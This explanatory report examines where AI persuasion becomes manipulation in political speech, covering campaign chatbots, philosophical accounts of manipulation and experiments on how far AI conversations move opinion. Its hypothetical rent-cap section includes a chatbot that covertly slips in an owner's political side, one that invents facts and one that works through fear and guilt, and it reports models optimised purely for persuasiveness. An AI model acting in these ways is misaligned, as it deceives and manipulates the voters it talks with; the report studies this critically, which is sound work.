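# Where legitimate AI persuasion ends and manipulation begins in political speech

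## Political argument written by language models, and what manipulation means

A language model is a computer program trained on a very large body of text to write. A chatbot is a language model that people talk to by typing. Political campaigns now use language models, including chatbots, to write to voters and reply to them, and voters ask general chatbots such as ChatGPT about candidates and ballot measures. These conversations can change minds. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, found that AI systems moved people's opinions further than champion debaters and professional canvassers did.

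People object to how a political campaign tries to change minds, but hardly ever to the attempt itself. They usually call the objectionable methods "manipulation". Philosophers disagree about what the word means, so a chatbot can be manipulative on one definition and not on another.

### What language models do in politics

Drafting is the least visible use of AI in campaigns. Political consultants told Deseret News (2026) that campaigns use AI to draft speeches, write social media statements and research opponents, and that some use it to produce whole websites and pieces of mail. Staff can still read these texts before voters do, so drafting with AI raises few questions beyond those that human speechwriters already raised.

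Text-message conversations are different because replies go out within seconds and nobody reads them first. In the campaigns for the November 2026 US midterm elections, a person almost always wrote and sent the opening text, as the Republican strategist Eric Wilson explained in NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms* (2026). If the recipient answered, a language model took over, using approved material and instructions from the campaign on how to engage voters. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) reports that such a system can carry on thousands of conversations a day. It records the concerns that voters raise, and some campaigns also have it argue for their side. Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for a West Virginia seat in the House of Representatives, described himself as "personally pretty against AI" but adopted the chatbots as one more way to make people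 feel that the campaign was listening to them.

A chatbot used in a Wisconsin election earlier that year gives a better idea of scale. Defend Our Courts, a group that wanted the liberal judge Chris Taylor to win a seat on the state's Supreme Court, worked with a company called Convos to build it. According to Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026), the group texted more than 1.1 million people whom it had identified as undecided. The chatbot introduced itself as "a virtual assistant standing by to answer your questions", and over 10,000 people replied, about one in a hundred. Taylor won by a wide margin, so the result is no evidence that the chatbot made a difference. Convos's co-founder said that the chatbot relied solely on data from Defend Our Courts, which means that voters who asked it questions got answers based on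 one side's information.

NPR gives a reply rate of 5 to 10 percent for such texts. Yet a partner at Vector Political, another firm in the business, told NPR that it had sent two and a half million texts and had 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, which is again about one percent. The rates may differ because many people received several texts, or because a one-word reply does not count as a conversation. Either way, a small share of recipients reply, and some of them talk to these systems at length.

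In the third use, the voter starts the conversation. Javaid (2026), in *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote*, reported on voters who had AI research their ballots and even asked it whom to vote for. No campaign commissions these answers, and they can be badly wrong. Wilkins (2026), in *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit*, reported on a review of 3,000 AI-generated voter guides in which leading chatbots got basic information wrong at rates as high as 48 percent. Campaigns have also learned to influence the answers. WTOP's *how ai is starting to influence political campaigns* (2026) describes campaigns that expand policy blurbs into detailed pages because chatbots use the language on those pages in their answers to voters.

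In this report, a sponsor is the person or organisation on whose behalf a language model argues. In Wisconsin the sponsor was Defend Our Courts. When a voter asks a general chatbot about the ballot, there is normally no sponsor, but if there were one, the voter would have trouble finding out.

### Persuasion, manipulation and coercion

Persuasion is any attempt to change what someone believes, wants or does by communicating with them. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) uses the word in this broad sense, which avoids deciding in advance which persuasion is acceptable, though some writers reserve it for argument alone. Rational persuasion offers reasons and evidence that the person can examine and reject. Manipulation is also a kind of persuasion, but it is harder to define. Coercion is not persuasion, because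 it gets someone to act by force or by threats that leave no reasonable alternative.

Suppose a landlord opposes a local rent limit. If he shows his tenants the city's estimate of what the limit would cost, he is persuading them rationally. If he tells them it will double their taxes, knowing that it won't, almost anyone would say he is manipulating them. If he threatens to evict anyone who puts up a sign supporting the limit, he is coercing them.

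Manipulation probably doesn't include every form of influence other than rational persuasion and coercion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) gives the example of dressing up for an interview. People do this to make an impression, though good clothes on one day are poor evidence of what someone is like on other days. Dressing up influences the interviewer without offering much of a reason, but it would be odd to call it manipulation.

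A second difficulty is that real messages mix rational persuasion with manipulation. El-Sayed and colleagues describe a fitness coach who cites sound evidence about exercise and, in the same session, shames the client about their body. They conclude that the distinction between the two matters in theory but is hard to sustain in practice. That seems right about whole conversations, but the distinction is easier to draw if one judges the evidence and the shaming separately.

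People also call tactics such as gerrymandering, or drawing electoral districts to favour one party, "manipulation". Noggle (2021), in *Manipulation in Politics*, calls this situational manipulation because it changes the situation and need not change anyone's mind. It is not persuasion, since it does not work by communicating with voters, and chatbots play little part in it.

### Two questions about manipulation

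The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates two questions that people tend to treat as one when arguing about manipulation. The identification question is which influences are manipulative, and the evaluation question is when and why manipulation is wrong.

The entry uses an example to show how hard the identification question is. Irving has failed to convince Tonya by giving her reasons, so he tries other things. He might exaggerate the advantages of what he wants, make her feel guilty, nag her, make her doubt her own judgement, or let her know he will sulk. People call all of these manipulation, but it is not obvious what exaggerating has in common with sulking, and some philosophers think no definition will cover the whole list.

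Few philosophers accept the strictest answer to the evaluation question, that manipulation is always wrong. If Tonya has hidden a bomb in a city and Irving, her interrogator, can save the inhabitants only by manipulating her, it is hard to believe that he should hold back. There are two milder answers. One is that manipulation is *pro tanto* wrong, meaning that it always counts against an act but other considerations can outweigh it. The other is that it is *prima facie* wrong, meaning that we should presume it is wrong, but some circumstances cancel that presumption, and then nothing is wrong with it at all.

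Suppose Irving also has a way to find the bomb without manipulation. He still has a reason to prefer it if the wrong of manipulation is merely outweighed, but not if the circumstances have cancelled that wrong. The philosopher Marcia Baron combines the two views, and her position seems the most plausible. In a game where everyone expects bluffing, a bluff is not even slightly wrong. Outside such settings manipulation is still wrong, though a great enough good can outweigh the wrong.

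Jongepier and Klenk (2022), in *Online manipulation*, report the philosopher Allen Wood's objection to defining manipulation as wrongful influence. When someone asks what is wrong with social media and we reply that it is manipulative, we think we have given a reason. If "manipulative" already meant "wrongful", the reply would only repeat the complaint. Wood also describes a politician who silences a heckler by skilful manipulation when the alternative was to have security remove him, and we might well applaud this.

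Manipulation can be wrong even when it benefits people, so a bad outcome can't be the only reason it is wrong. If a campaign tricks a voter into supporting a law that makes her better off, she still has grounds for complaint. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes outcome harm, which depends on whether the person ends up worse off, from process harm, which is the attempt to undermine their reasoning, whether or not it succeeds. The voter has suffered process harm. Others think manipulation is wrong because the person loses autonomy, the ability to govern their own choices, or because it treats them as a device to operate.

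### Three accounts, and the matter of intent

Three answers to the identification question matter most for political argument.

On the rational-agency account, influence is legitimate when it works through a person's ability to weigh reasons, and manipulative when it uses that ability to make them weigh reasons badly.

On the bypass account, manipulation influences people without engaging their conscious reasoning. In most versions, this happens because the influence or its aim is hidden.

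On the trickery account, manipulation leads a person into a faulty mental state, such as a false belief, a misplaced emotion, or a bad reason they mistake for a good one.

None of the three accounts easily covers nagging and sulking, which can be done openly and without deceiving anyone. Some philosophers therefore add a pressure account, in which some manipulation works by making it unpleasant or disadvantageous to refuse, short of coercion.

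Many philosophers hold that only someone with intentions can manipulate, and it is doubtful that a language model, unlike Irving, has any. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several responses. One can drop the requirement of intent, say that machines manipulate only in a looser sense, or trace the manipulation back to designers who took too little care over how their system would influence people. The last suits campaign chatbots best, because a sponsor chose the instructions and could have tested the results. But Noggle points out that dozens of people may have worked on a single campaign advertisement, and that if manipulation depends on what the manipulator believes, we need to know whose beliefs count. A chatbot also involves a software company and a model developer.

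### Why political speech is a hard case

Much discussion of honest persuasion assumes a conversation in which two people are trying to find something out together. The political theorist Keith Dowding, whose work Noggle discusses, turned this idea into conditions for persuasion in a democracy. One is that the persuader should want both parties to learn the truth or reach agreement, and should be willing to change their own mind if the other person has the better argument. No campaign chatbot can meet that condition, since its sponsor fixed the conclusion before the conversation began, and most human canvassers can't meet it either. That doesn't mean they all manipulate, because Dowding's conditions are meant to guarantee that persuasion is free of manipulation, and persuasion can be free of it without meeting them. Everyone expects an advocate to be partial, and voters can allow for that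 as long as they know they are listening to one. Noggle cites Nathaniel Klemp's term for this middle ground, "strategic persuasion", which is less than ideal but a legitimate part of politics.

Political speech can appeal to emotion without being manipulative. Churchill's wartime speeches stirred emotions, as do public warnings about texting while driving, and Noggle finds it implausible to call these manipulative. Two of the advertisements that writers most often cite as manipulative also worked on emotion, in their case fear. The 1964 "Daisy" advertisement for Lyndon Johnson cut from a small child counting flowers to a nuclear explosion, and hinted that his opponent would start a war. The 1988 "Willie Horton" advertisement against Michael Dukakis featured a convicted murderer who committed further violent crimes while on furlough from a Massachusetts prison. But war and crime are frightening,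 and a voter who felt nothing about them would not judge any better. A test that classed every appeal to emotion as manipulation would therefore rule out a good deal of sensible political speech.

The last difficulty is that voters have authority over the result. If a doctor steers a patient towards an operation, we can check whether the patient recovered. On a ballot measure, nobody has the authority to tell voters the right answer, and the result is legitimate in large part because they chose it. This makes manipulation more serious in a vote than in a shop. Noggle quotes the political theorist Assef Sharon's worry that the judgements of manipulated voters "express no independent will", in which case winning the vote does not give a government the consent it claims. But the voters' authority is also a reason to be slow to allege manipulation. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes,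 people can use the charge to dismiss choices they dislike, especially the choices of those outside the elite. Anyone who says that a million voters were manipulated ought to have good evidence, because the claim implies that their votes deserve less respect.

### Six versions of one chatbot

Suppose a city is about to vote on a measure that would limit increases in a tenant's rent to 4 percent a year. An undecided voter talks with a chatbot that supports the measure. There are six versions of this conversation.

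- **Version A** opens by naming the campaign that runs it. Everything it writes is accurate, and all of it favours the measure. It explains what the cap would save a typical tenant, and it does not volunteer the worry that caps discourage new building.
- **Version B** is like A, but much faster. It answers each message at once with a dozen true claims: figures, studies, the experience of other cities. After ten minutes the voter has read several dozen and could have checked two or three.
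- **Version C** also names the campaign, and it sounds just as well informed, but nobody has checked what it claims and some of it is false. It mentions a city where a cap cut homelessness by a third, and there is no such city. Nobody told it to lie.
- **Version D** is a general assistant whose owner has told it to slip in support for the measure. The voter asks for help with her household budget. She gets good help, along with a remark, accurate as far as it goes, about how much easier her budget would be under the cap. She has no idea that the owner takes a side.
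- **Version E** names the campaign and states no falsehoods, but works through fear and guilt. It asks the voter to picture her elderly neighbour losing her home, and then to imagine knowing that she could have prevented it.
- **Version F** names the campaign, keeps to the truth and picks its arguments to suit each voter. A mother who rents reads about children who can stay at the same school. A retired man who lets out one flat reads about tenants who stay longer. Neither sees what the other saw.

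Version D is stealth persuasion, which a sponsor slips into a conversation about something else. The other five versions are overt persuasion, which takes place in a conversation openly about the issue. Version F also uses tailoring, which means fitting a message to what the sponsor knows or infers about one person.

A real chatbot could do most of these things in a single conversation. Separating them lets us ask which feature, if any, turns advocacy into manipulation. All six versions concern the same measure, so a reader's opinion of rent control should not affect the answer. Anyone inclined to excuse version E because the cap is a good idea can check that judgment by imagining the landlords' association running the same chatbot against it.

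### How experiments measure persuasion

To measure how much a chatbot changes people's views, researchers need to know what those people would have thought without its arguments. Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants to rate their agreement with a British policy stance on a scale from 0 to 100. They then randomly assigned each person to a text conversation with an AI or human persuader, or to a control group that chatted with ChatGPT about a neutral, non-political topic. The persuasive conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes. Afterwards, everyone rated the stance again.

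In an invented example, a thousand voters rate the rent cap, and their average is 50. Half of them talk to version A, and their average rises to 58. The other half, the control group, chat about gardening, and their average rises to 51 because people's answers vary a little when they're asked twice. The effect of version A is the difference between the two groups' final averages, 58 minus 51, or 7 percentage points. Without the control group, the researchers would have overstated the effect as 8 points.

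Other studies use other scales, so researchers often convert their results into standard deviations (SD). The standard deviation measures how widely people's answers spread around the average. If it is 28 points in the rent study, a shift of 7 points is 7/28, or 0.25 SD. On a scale from 1 to 7 with a standard deviation of 1.6, a shift of 0.4 would also be 0.25 SD. However, the converted figure depends on how much opinions varied to begin with. Among voters with more similar opinions and a standard deviation of 20 points, the same 7-point shift would be 0.35 SD.

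An average shift of 7 points does not mean that 7 percent of voters changed sides. Someone who goes from 20 to 27 still opposes the cap, while someone who goes from 47 to 54 now supports it. The average would also be the same if everybody moved by 7 points or if one person in ten moved by 70 and the rest did not move.

What the control group did also matters. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) includes a comparison between conversations and a fixed AI-written message, which isolates the effect of the back-and-forth. Akbulut and colleagues gave their control group information cards that leaned to one side. Their figures therefore show how much more effect a conversation has than slanted reading, and aren't directly comparable with figures from a study whose control group had a non-political conversation.

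The most important limit is that a shift in opinion does not show whether people were manipulated. If version C, with its invented city, also brings its voters to 58, its effect is 7 points, the same as that of the accurate version A. Akbulut and colleagues therefore call their measure "persuasive efficacy" rather than manipulative efficacy, since people may have moved because of good arguments, bad ones or both. To tell the two versions apart, someone has to examine what the chatbots wrote. Hackenburg and colleagues counted fact-checkable claims, meaning statements that one could check against evidence, and then assessed how many were accurate. Akbulut and colleagues counted manipulative cues, which are features of a message such as an appeal to guilt or false urgency. They found that the frequency of these cues did not consistently predict how far people moved, so a large shift is poor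 evidence of manipulation, which may also be present when the shift is small.

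## How far AI conversations move political opinion

In experiments, a conversation with a chatbot that is trying to persuade typically moves people's agreement with a policy by about 8 to 14 points out of 100, and their preference between two famous presidential candidates by about 2 to 4 points. The size of these effects does not show that they are manipulative. The experiments are still useful because they measure the effect of changing one chatbot feature at a time, and deciding what counts as manipulation requires judging those features.

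### What makes a chatbot more persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* reports the largest set of experiments. Several of its researchers later worked on the 2026 comparison with human experts. Between December 2024 and May 2025, 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. The researchers told the model which side to argue. Participants could leave after two exchanges and still be paid, but the average conversation lasted seven exchanges and nine minutes.

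A conversation persuaded people more than a single message did. Those who talked with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, moved 2.9 points further than those who read a 200-word message from the same model. For GPT-4.5, a larger model, the difference was 3.6 points. Some of this difference may come from length, since the model can write more than 200 words in a conversation.

Larger models were slightly more persuasive. The researchers measured size by the computation used in a model's initial training, and each tenfold increase was associated with 1.6 more points of persuasion. The training that companies add afterwards to make a model better at conversation mattered more. Two versions of GPT-4o that the researchers believed to be equal in size differed by 3.5 points, which is more than the 3.2 points they estimated a hundredfold increase in computation would add.

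The researchers also trained models specifically to persuade. They used 56,283 earlier conversations to build a second model, called a reward model, that predicted how far a reply would shift the other person's opinion. At every turn the chatbot wrote at least 12 candidate replies and sent the one with the highest prediction. This added 2.3 points to the effect of freely downloadable models and about 0.6 points to that of commercial ones. The effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a downloadable model small enough to run on a laptop, rose from about 6 points to about 9, level with the older version of GPT-4o. So a group with little money could have a persuasive chatbot without any AI company's permission.

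How far a model moved people also depended on its instructions. Told only to be as persuasive as it could, a model moved people by 8.3 points on average. Told to concentrate on facts and evidence, it moved them by 10.6. Two techniques that persuasion researchers had thought promising did worse than the basic instruction: moral reframing, which puts the case in terms of the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, which relies on sympathetic listening and the exchange of personal experiences. Giving the model information about the individual added less than a point.

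The researchers then estimated that a chatbot with the best combination of all these features would move opinion by 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who initially disagreed with the position. The same features tended to make the models less accurate.

### Candidates and ballot measures

The commentary *AI chatbots can persuade voters* describes the main experiment in a 2025 *Nature* study by Lin and colleagues. Before the 2024 US presidential election, more than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The researchers instructed the model to be respectful, keep to facts and fit its arguments to each person's stated political preferences.

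In conversations of about six minutes, a chatbot arguing for Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, according to AEI's *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion*. Brewminate reports that the chatbot arguing for Trump moved Harris supporters a little over two points towards him. Chatbots moved people much further in other votes, by about 10 points before the 2025 national elections in Canada and Poland and by 10 to 14 points on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs.

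The most likely explanation is that Americans had spent nine years forming an opinion of Trump and hardly any time forming one about psychedelics. If so, a chatbot can sway opinion most on measures like the 4 percent rent cap, because many voters will first hear the arguments from the chatbot.

### Compared with campaign advertisements

AEI puts the effect on likely Trump voters at roughly four times that of the average political advertisement tested in 2016 and 2020. But the advertising figures come from different experiments with different participants, and Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) object in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* that one can't safely assume an effect measured in one setting will hold in another. They tested AI conversations and political advertisements in the same experiment in August 2025, with 12,988 participants across two issues.

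One issue was whether immigrants who are in the United States illegally should be able to attend state colleges at the lower tuition residents pay. Some participants watched a 30-to-60-second video of a person arguing for the policy. Others chatted with one of four AI models that argued for it, and a control group watched something unrelated. The video raised the share of people who supported the policy by 13.5 percentage points, and the AI conversation raised it by 20.3.

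These numbers look bigger than the ones above mainly because Chen and colleagues counted how many people supported the policy, rather than averaging how far everyone's opinion moved.

The comparison is weaker for the second issue, a $15 minimum wage, because a technical fault made the video opposing it show up as a blank page. Chen and colleagues instead took the effect of an advertisement from an earlier experiment and adjusted it for differences between the two groups of participants. The adjusted effect was 5.9 percentage points, compared with 13.6 for the chatbots. In a further experiment in November 2025, with 6,157 people and newer models, each chatbot argued against the participant's existing view. The effects ranged from 11.8 percentage points for xAI's Grok 4 to 18.7 for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

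A conversation with a current model changes opinions more than an advertisement does, but it also takes much more of the voter's time. In the first experiment, the typical chatbot wrote 614 words over seven exchanges. On the immigration question, the video had two-thirds of the chatbots' effect in a minute or less, so it may have been more persuasive per minute. An advertisement can also reach people who don't want to discuss immigration.

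### AI against debaters and canvassers

A human persuader in conversation is a harder test for AI than an advertisement, because a person can reply. Hackenburg and colleagues ran four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. Participants did not know whether they were talking to a person or an AI. In the first three experiments, the AI was one of several leading models and was told to argue from facts and evidence, the instruction that had worked best in the earlier research.

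The researchers sought out skilled human opponents. They started with 132 ordinary people from an online survey panel, then held a four-round persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants and kept 87 of the best. They also recruited 56 competitive debaters, all of whom had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, including four former world champions. The debaters voted on which issues to argue about, did about eight hours of paid research and could earn bonuses for beating their rivals. The last group was 19 professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically had about 10,000 canvassing conversations in their careers.

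| Human persuaders | Shift compared with control group (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The tournament winners were clearly more persuasive than ordinary people, but the AI's lead over the winners was larger than the winners' lead over everyone else. The researchers also estimated a separate effect for each of 275 people in the first two experiments. The highest was 9.9 points, compared with 13.9 for the AI. Among participants who initially opposed the position, 48 percent supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to the different groups of humans.

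This is strong evidence about text conversations between strangers. It doesn't show that a chatbot would be more persuasive than a neighbour at the door or a friend whose political judgement the voter already trusts. The researchers also disabled copying and pasting to stop people from using AI, so the human debaters had to type everything as they went.

### Coaching the humans and slowing down the AI

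Hackenburg and colleagues then tried to close the gap between the debaters and the AI from both sides. They gave 43 of the debaters two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. The debaters could practise against the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions and see how much each of their earlier conversations had changed the other person's opinion. They could also look up what the AI would have written in their place at any point in an old transcript.

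After the coaching, they wrote longer messages and made about 50% more claims, but their effect rose by only 1.0 point, which could easily be chance. The AI's lead over them was 6.0 points in the first experiment, where the AI did somewhat better than its average in the table, and 4.1 points after the coaching.

Slowing down the AI worked much better. In the first experiment, debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI replied with 294 words in under a second. The researchers then made some of the AI systems wait about 92 seconds before each reply and write about 51 words. Language models follow word limits only loosely, so the researchers adjusted the limit daily. If messages had averaged 61 words halfway through the experiment, the researchers would ask for 41 words in the second half to bring the overall average back to 51.

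Under these limits, the AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The estimated difference was 0.0 points, with a 95 percent confidence interval (roughly, the range of true differences that fit the data) from 1.7 points in the debaters' favour to 1.6 in the AI's. The slowed AI was also 4.2 points less persuasive than the same systems without limits. People were randomly assigned to one version or the other, so the limits must have caused that drop.

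The full-speed AI resembles version B of the rent-cap chatbot, which answers every message with a dozen claims, and the slowed one is closer to version A. The comparison shows that volume and speed make a chatbot more persuasive, but not whether they do so by informing people or by overwhelming them. Voters would have grounds for complaint only if they were overwhelmed.

### Counting the claims

Hackenburg and colleagues think the advantage comes from fact-checkable claims. The AI made about 37 of them per conversation at full speed and about 12 when slowed. Across 13 groups of conversations, some with human persuaders and some with AI, the average number of claims accounted for 89 percent of the differences in average opinion shift (R² = 0.89). The count includes false claims.

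Other results support this explanation. The relationship was about as strong within the human groups alone and within the AI groups alone, so it isn't simply that AI makes more claims and is more persuasive for some other reason. The number of claims also predicted the effect better than the number of words did. When the researchers slowed the AI down, people's ratings of how much they had learned and how strong the arguments were fell by about 12 points, while ratings of how well it understood them fell by about 7. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* had found a similar pattern across its eight instructions, where each additional claim was associated with 0.3 points more persuasion.

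But 13 averages can't establish that claims are the cause, because the groups with many claims also had longer messages and faster replies. The experiment that slowed the AI does establish a cause, but it changed message length, reply speed and the number of claims together, so any of them could have contributed to the effect.

The coached debaters don't fit the theory well. The reported increase of 1.6 claims, or 54 percent, implies that they ended up making between four and five claims per conversation. The slowed AI made about 12 but was no more persuasive. Either the debaters chose better claims, or something other than claims helped them persuade people.

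Averages are also a poor guide to single conversations, where the evidence that information persuades people is weaker. Chen and colleagues had a language model rate 4,790 of their conversations for ten persuasion strategies, on a scale from 1 to 5. Conversations with more sources, evidence and numbers did not move people noticeably further. Telling models to argue from information made no overall difference, but the results varied widely between models. In the November experiment, the instruction raised the effect of Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 17.4 to 20.3 percentage points but cut that of OpenAI's GPT-5 from 20.4 to 11.0.

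The strategy most closely associated with a change of opinion in these conversations was urging people to act, for instance by signing a petition. The change of opinion probably led to the urging, since a chatbot has more reason to mention a petition to someone who is already starting to agree. The same problem affects the result about evidence. If chatbots give more statistics to people who resist, the statistics will look ineffective even when they help to persuade.

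There is good evidence that a chatbot persuades more when it can write a lot quickly, and reasonable evidence that the claims it makes are a large part of the reason. But adding facts does not seem to make every chatbot more persuasive.

### Donations, and what is left months later

People can change their answers on a survey without being willing to act on them. In the fourth experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, 2,888 people talked with either an AI or one of 18 canvassers, or were in a control group that had a conversation about something unrelated. Each person then received a £1 bonus and could donate any part of it to the charity Save the Children. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for this charity for seven years.

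The canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence. Most of the AI's advantage came from donors giving more, though it also persuaded a few more people to give at all. The result shows that AI persuasion can change behaviour, but participants had little at stake because they were giving away money that the researchers had just handed to them. It is therefore weak evidence that AI can change how people vote.

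The effects shrink over time. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, between 36 and 42 percent of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after a month. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues asked people from the first three experiments about the same issues again, 5 to 10 months after the conversations, and 2,782 answered. Among these people, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points immediately after the conversation to 1.9. The effect of human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was not distinguishable from zero. In the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new £1 donation about four and a half months later.

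A remaining effect of even 1.9 points is surprising most of a year after a single chat of about 14 minutes. It also makes it less likely that participants were only telling the researchers what they wanted to hear, since people are unlikely to keep that up for months. For a campaign, though, the decay matters more than the effect that remains. A conversation in the last weeks before a vote might keep a good part of its effect, but one from the previous winter would keep very little.

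### How often such conversations happen

The participants in all these experiments were paid. Outside a study, voters have to want to talk to a chatbot about politics, and most don't. In Wisconsin, only about 1% of the people Defend Our Courts texted replied to its chatbot. Even if the chatbot moved everyone who replied by 12.9 points, which is a generous assumption, the average shift among everyone texted would be about 0.13 points.

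People also start political conversations with general chatbots, but these make up a small share of their use. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) draws on 250,000 conversations with its chatbot Claude from a single week before the elections. Of the US conversations, 5.75 percent touched on politics, public policy or social issues, and 0.51 percent were about elections or voting. Users asked whom or what to vote for in only about one in ten thousand. Free Systems' *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude*, which evidently defined politics more narrowly, found that it made up about half a percent of conversations and ranked next to home furnishing as a topic. Only 3 percent of those political conversations ended in advice or a recommendation.

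The share of conversations about politics rises steeply near a vote. On Election Day, about 10 percent of US conversations with Claude touched on politics and more than 5 percent were about elections or voting, according to Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026). The elections figure was ten times the earlier one. Most people wanted information, such as where a candidate stood on an issue, but they were much more likely to ask for help weighing the options or deciding in judicial races and on ballot measures. If opinions move most easily on little-known questions like these, people are asking for guidance where it can influence them most.

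Some of these conversations are far longer than any in the experiments. Javaid describes Adam Johnson, a voter in West Virginia who went through his ballot with ChatGPT for hours. Nobody had instructed it to favour a candidate, and it replied that it shouldn't try to manipulate his views or tell him how to vote. But Rafael Batista, a researcher at Johns Hopkins University, told Javaid that a chatbot might select material that reinforces the way a person already leans, leaving them more confident without having learned much. The persuasion experiments would mostly not detect this, because they give the chatbot a side to argue and measure how far people move towards it.

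Simon argues in *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy* that AI is unlikely to have much influence on election results in the near future, and worries more about a slow loss of trust in institutions. The Wisconsin figures suggest that he is right about campaign texts, except perhaps in a very close race. His argument is less reassuring about general chatbots, because hundreds of millions of people already talk to them every week, and an owner who wanted to favour one side, as in version D, could do so without waiting for users to bring up politics.

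## Persuasion that works through a person's own judgement

The chatbots in these experiments mostly gave people reasons, which is how legitimate influence works on the rational-agency account. But on that account, someone can also manipulate people by giving them reasons, and it is hard to say whether a very fast, very well-informed chatbot does this.

Refusing to argue with people can be disrespectful too. In *The Ethics of Persuasion*, Galley argues that offering people reasons on moral questions is an essential way of recognising them as rational agents, and that it is paternalistic to give up on persuading them because we doubt they can engage with reasons. A campaign that sent tenants only slogans because it assumed they couldn't follow an argument about rent would hardly show them more respect than a chatbot that gives them a dozen statistics.

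### Hanna, Gorin and Renzo

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy groups together three philosophers who think manipulation damages a person's reasoning. Jason Hanna describes manipulation, or at least some of it, as intentionally using nonrational influences that make someone's deliberation worse. Moti Gorin describes it as influence that deliberately fails to track reasons, meaning that the manipulator picks a method because it works, whether or not it gives the person good grounds for what they do. Massimo Renzo thinks a manipulator exploits a person's capacity to act on reasons in order to undermine their efforts to respond to those reasons. The person then either does the wrong thing or does the right thing for the wrong reason.

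These definitions usually agree, but they give different answers in some medical cases. Some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to choose an operation when told that 90 percent survive it than when told that 10 percent die. Suppose a surgeon deliberately uses the friendlier wording on a frightened patient, and she agrees to an operation she would also have chosen if she had been calm. On Hanna's definition, the surgeon probably hasn't manipulated her, because the wording left her deliberation no worse than fear had already made it. On Gorin's definition, he has, because he chose the wording purely for its effect, even if he did so for her own good. On Renzo's definition, he has if the wording persuaded her rather than the odds, because she then agreed for the wrong reason, even though the choice was right.

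Campaigns nearly always believe they are steering people towards the right vote, so Hanna's definition would suit them best. A campaign could say that its nudge only undid the other side's scaremongering. Gorin and Renzo leave much less room for that defence.

All three differ from the bypass account, which holds that manipulation avoids conscious reasoning. Gorin, in *Reasons and the Wrongness of Manipulation*, describes a medical researcher who needs terminally ill volunteers. He tells them, truthfully, that a new drug has worse side effects than their current one but extends life for twice as long. He doesn't tell them that this means two months instead of one. He misuses the patients' judgement, but his plan still depends on it, because they have to see a longer life as a reason to join.

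A political conversation with a chatbot requires the voter to read, think and reply, so her reasoning is almost always engaged. If manipulation always bypassed her reasoning, a chatbot that argued openly could hardly ever manipulate her.

### Would the persuader stop?

Gorin's most useful suggestion is to test persuaders by what they would do if they realised, halfway through an argument, that it was unsound but their listener was accepting it. Someone engaged in rational persuasion would typically stop, because they want the listener to be convinced for the right reasons, whereas a manipulator has no such reason to stop.

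Surprisingly, the test implies that people can manipulate others with sound arguments. In one of Gorin's examples, someone plans to tell you an outrageous lie in two months. To win your trust, he spends those months giving you sensible advice, sound arguments and easily verified claims. If you later read his journal, you could reasonably say that he had been manipulating you all along. A campaign could do the same by answering voters' questions accurately all summer so that they would believe a false story in October.

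Some chatbots do badly on this test. One training method in the earlier British experiments had the chatbot send whichever candidate reply a reward model predicted would shift opinion most, without checking whether its argument was good. A sponsor who uses this method and adds no such check is choosing arguments the way Gorin's manipulator does, even when the chosen argument happens to be good.

Under Gorin's view, campaigns can still test their messages and keep the ones that work, as they always have, as long as they choose only among sound arguments. A human speechwriter who drops a popular line after learning that it is misleading meets this condition. A chatbot's sponsor could meet it too, by having someone check the claims and remove the bad ones even when they persuade.

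### The ideal of the better argument

To say that reasoning has gone wrong, we need some idea of how it goes well. According to NUS Law's *Manipulation and Practical Agency*, Renzo starts with how a well-functioning autonomous agent should ideally make choices, then describes manipulation as a distinctive interference with that process. For political argument, the best-known ideal comes from the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas. In it, people who disagree give each other reasons, anyone may question any claim, nobody threatens or deceives, and only the better argument decides the matter. Habermas called talk that aims at mutual understanding communicative action, and contrasted it with strategic action, in which a speaker tries to get a result out of the listener.

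A campaign chatbot is a tool for strategic action, and so are most leaflets and speeches. Habermas's ideal, like Keith Dowding's conditions for democratic persuasion, is too strict to mark the boundary of manipulation. It works better as a standard for judging how far the quality of the arguments, rather than something else about the conversation, changed the listener's mind.

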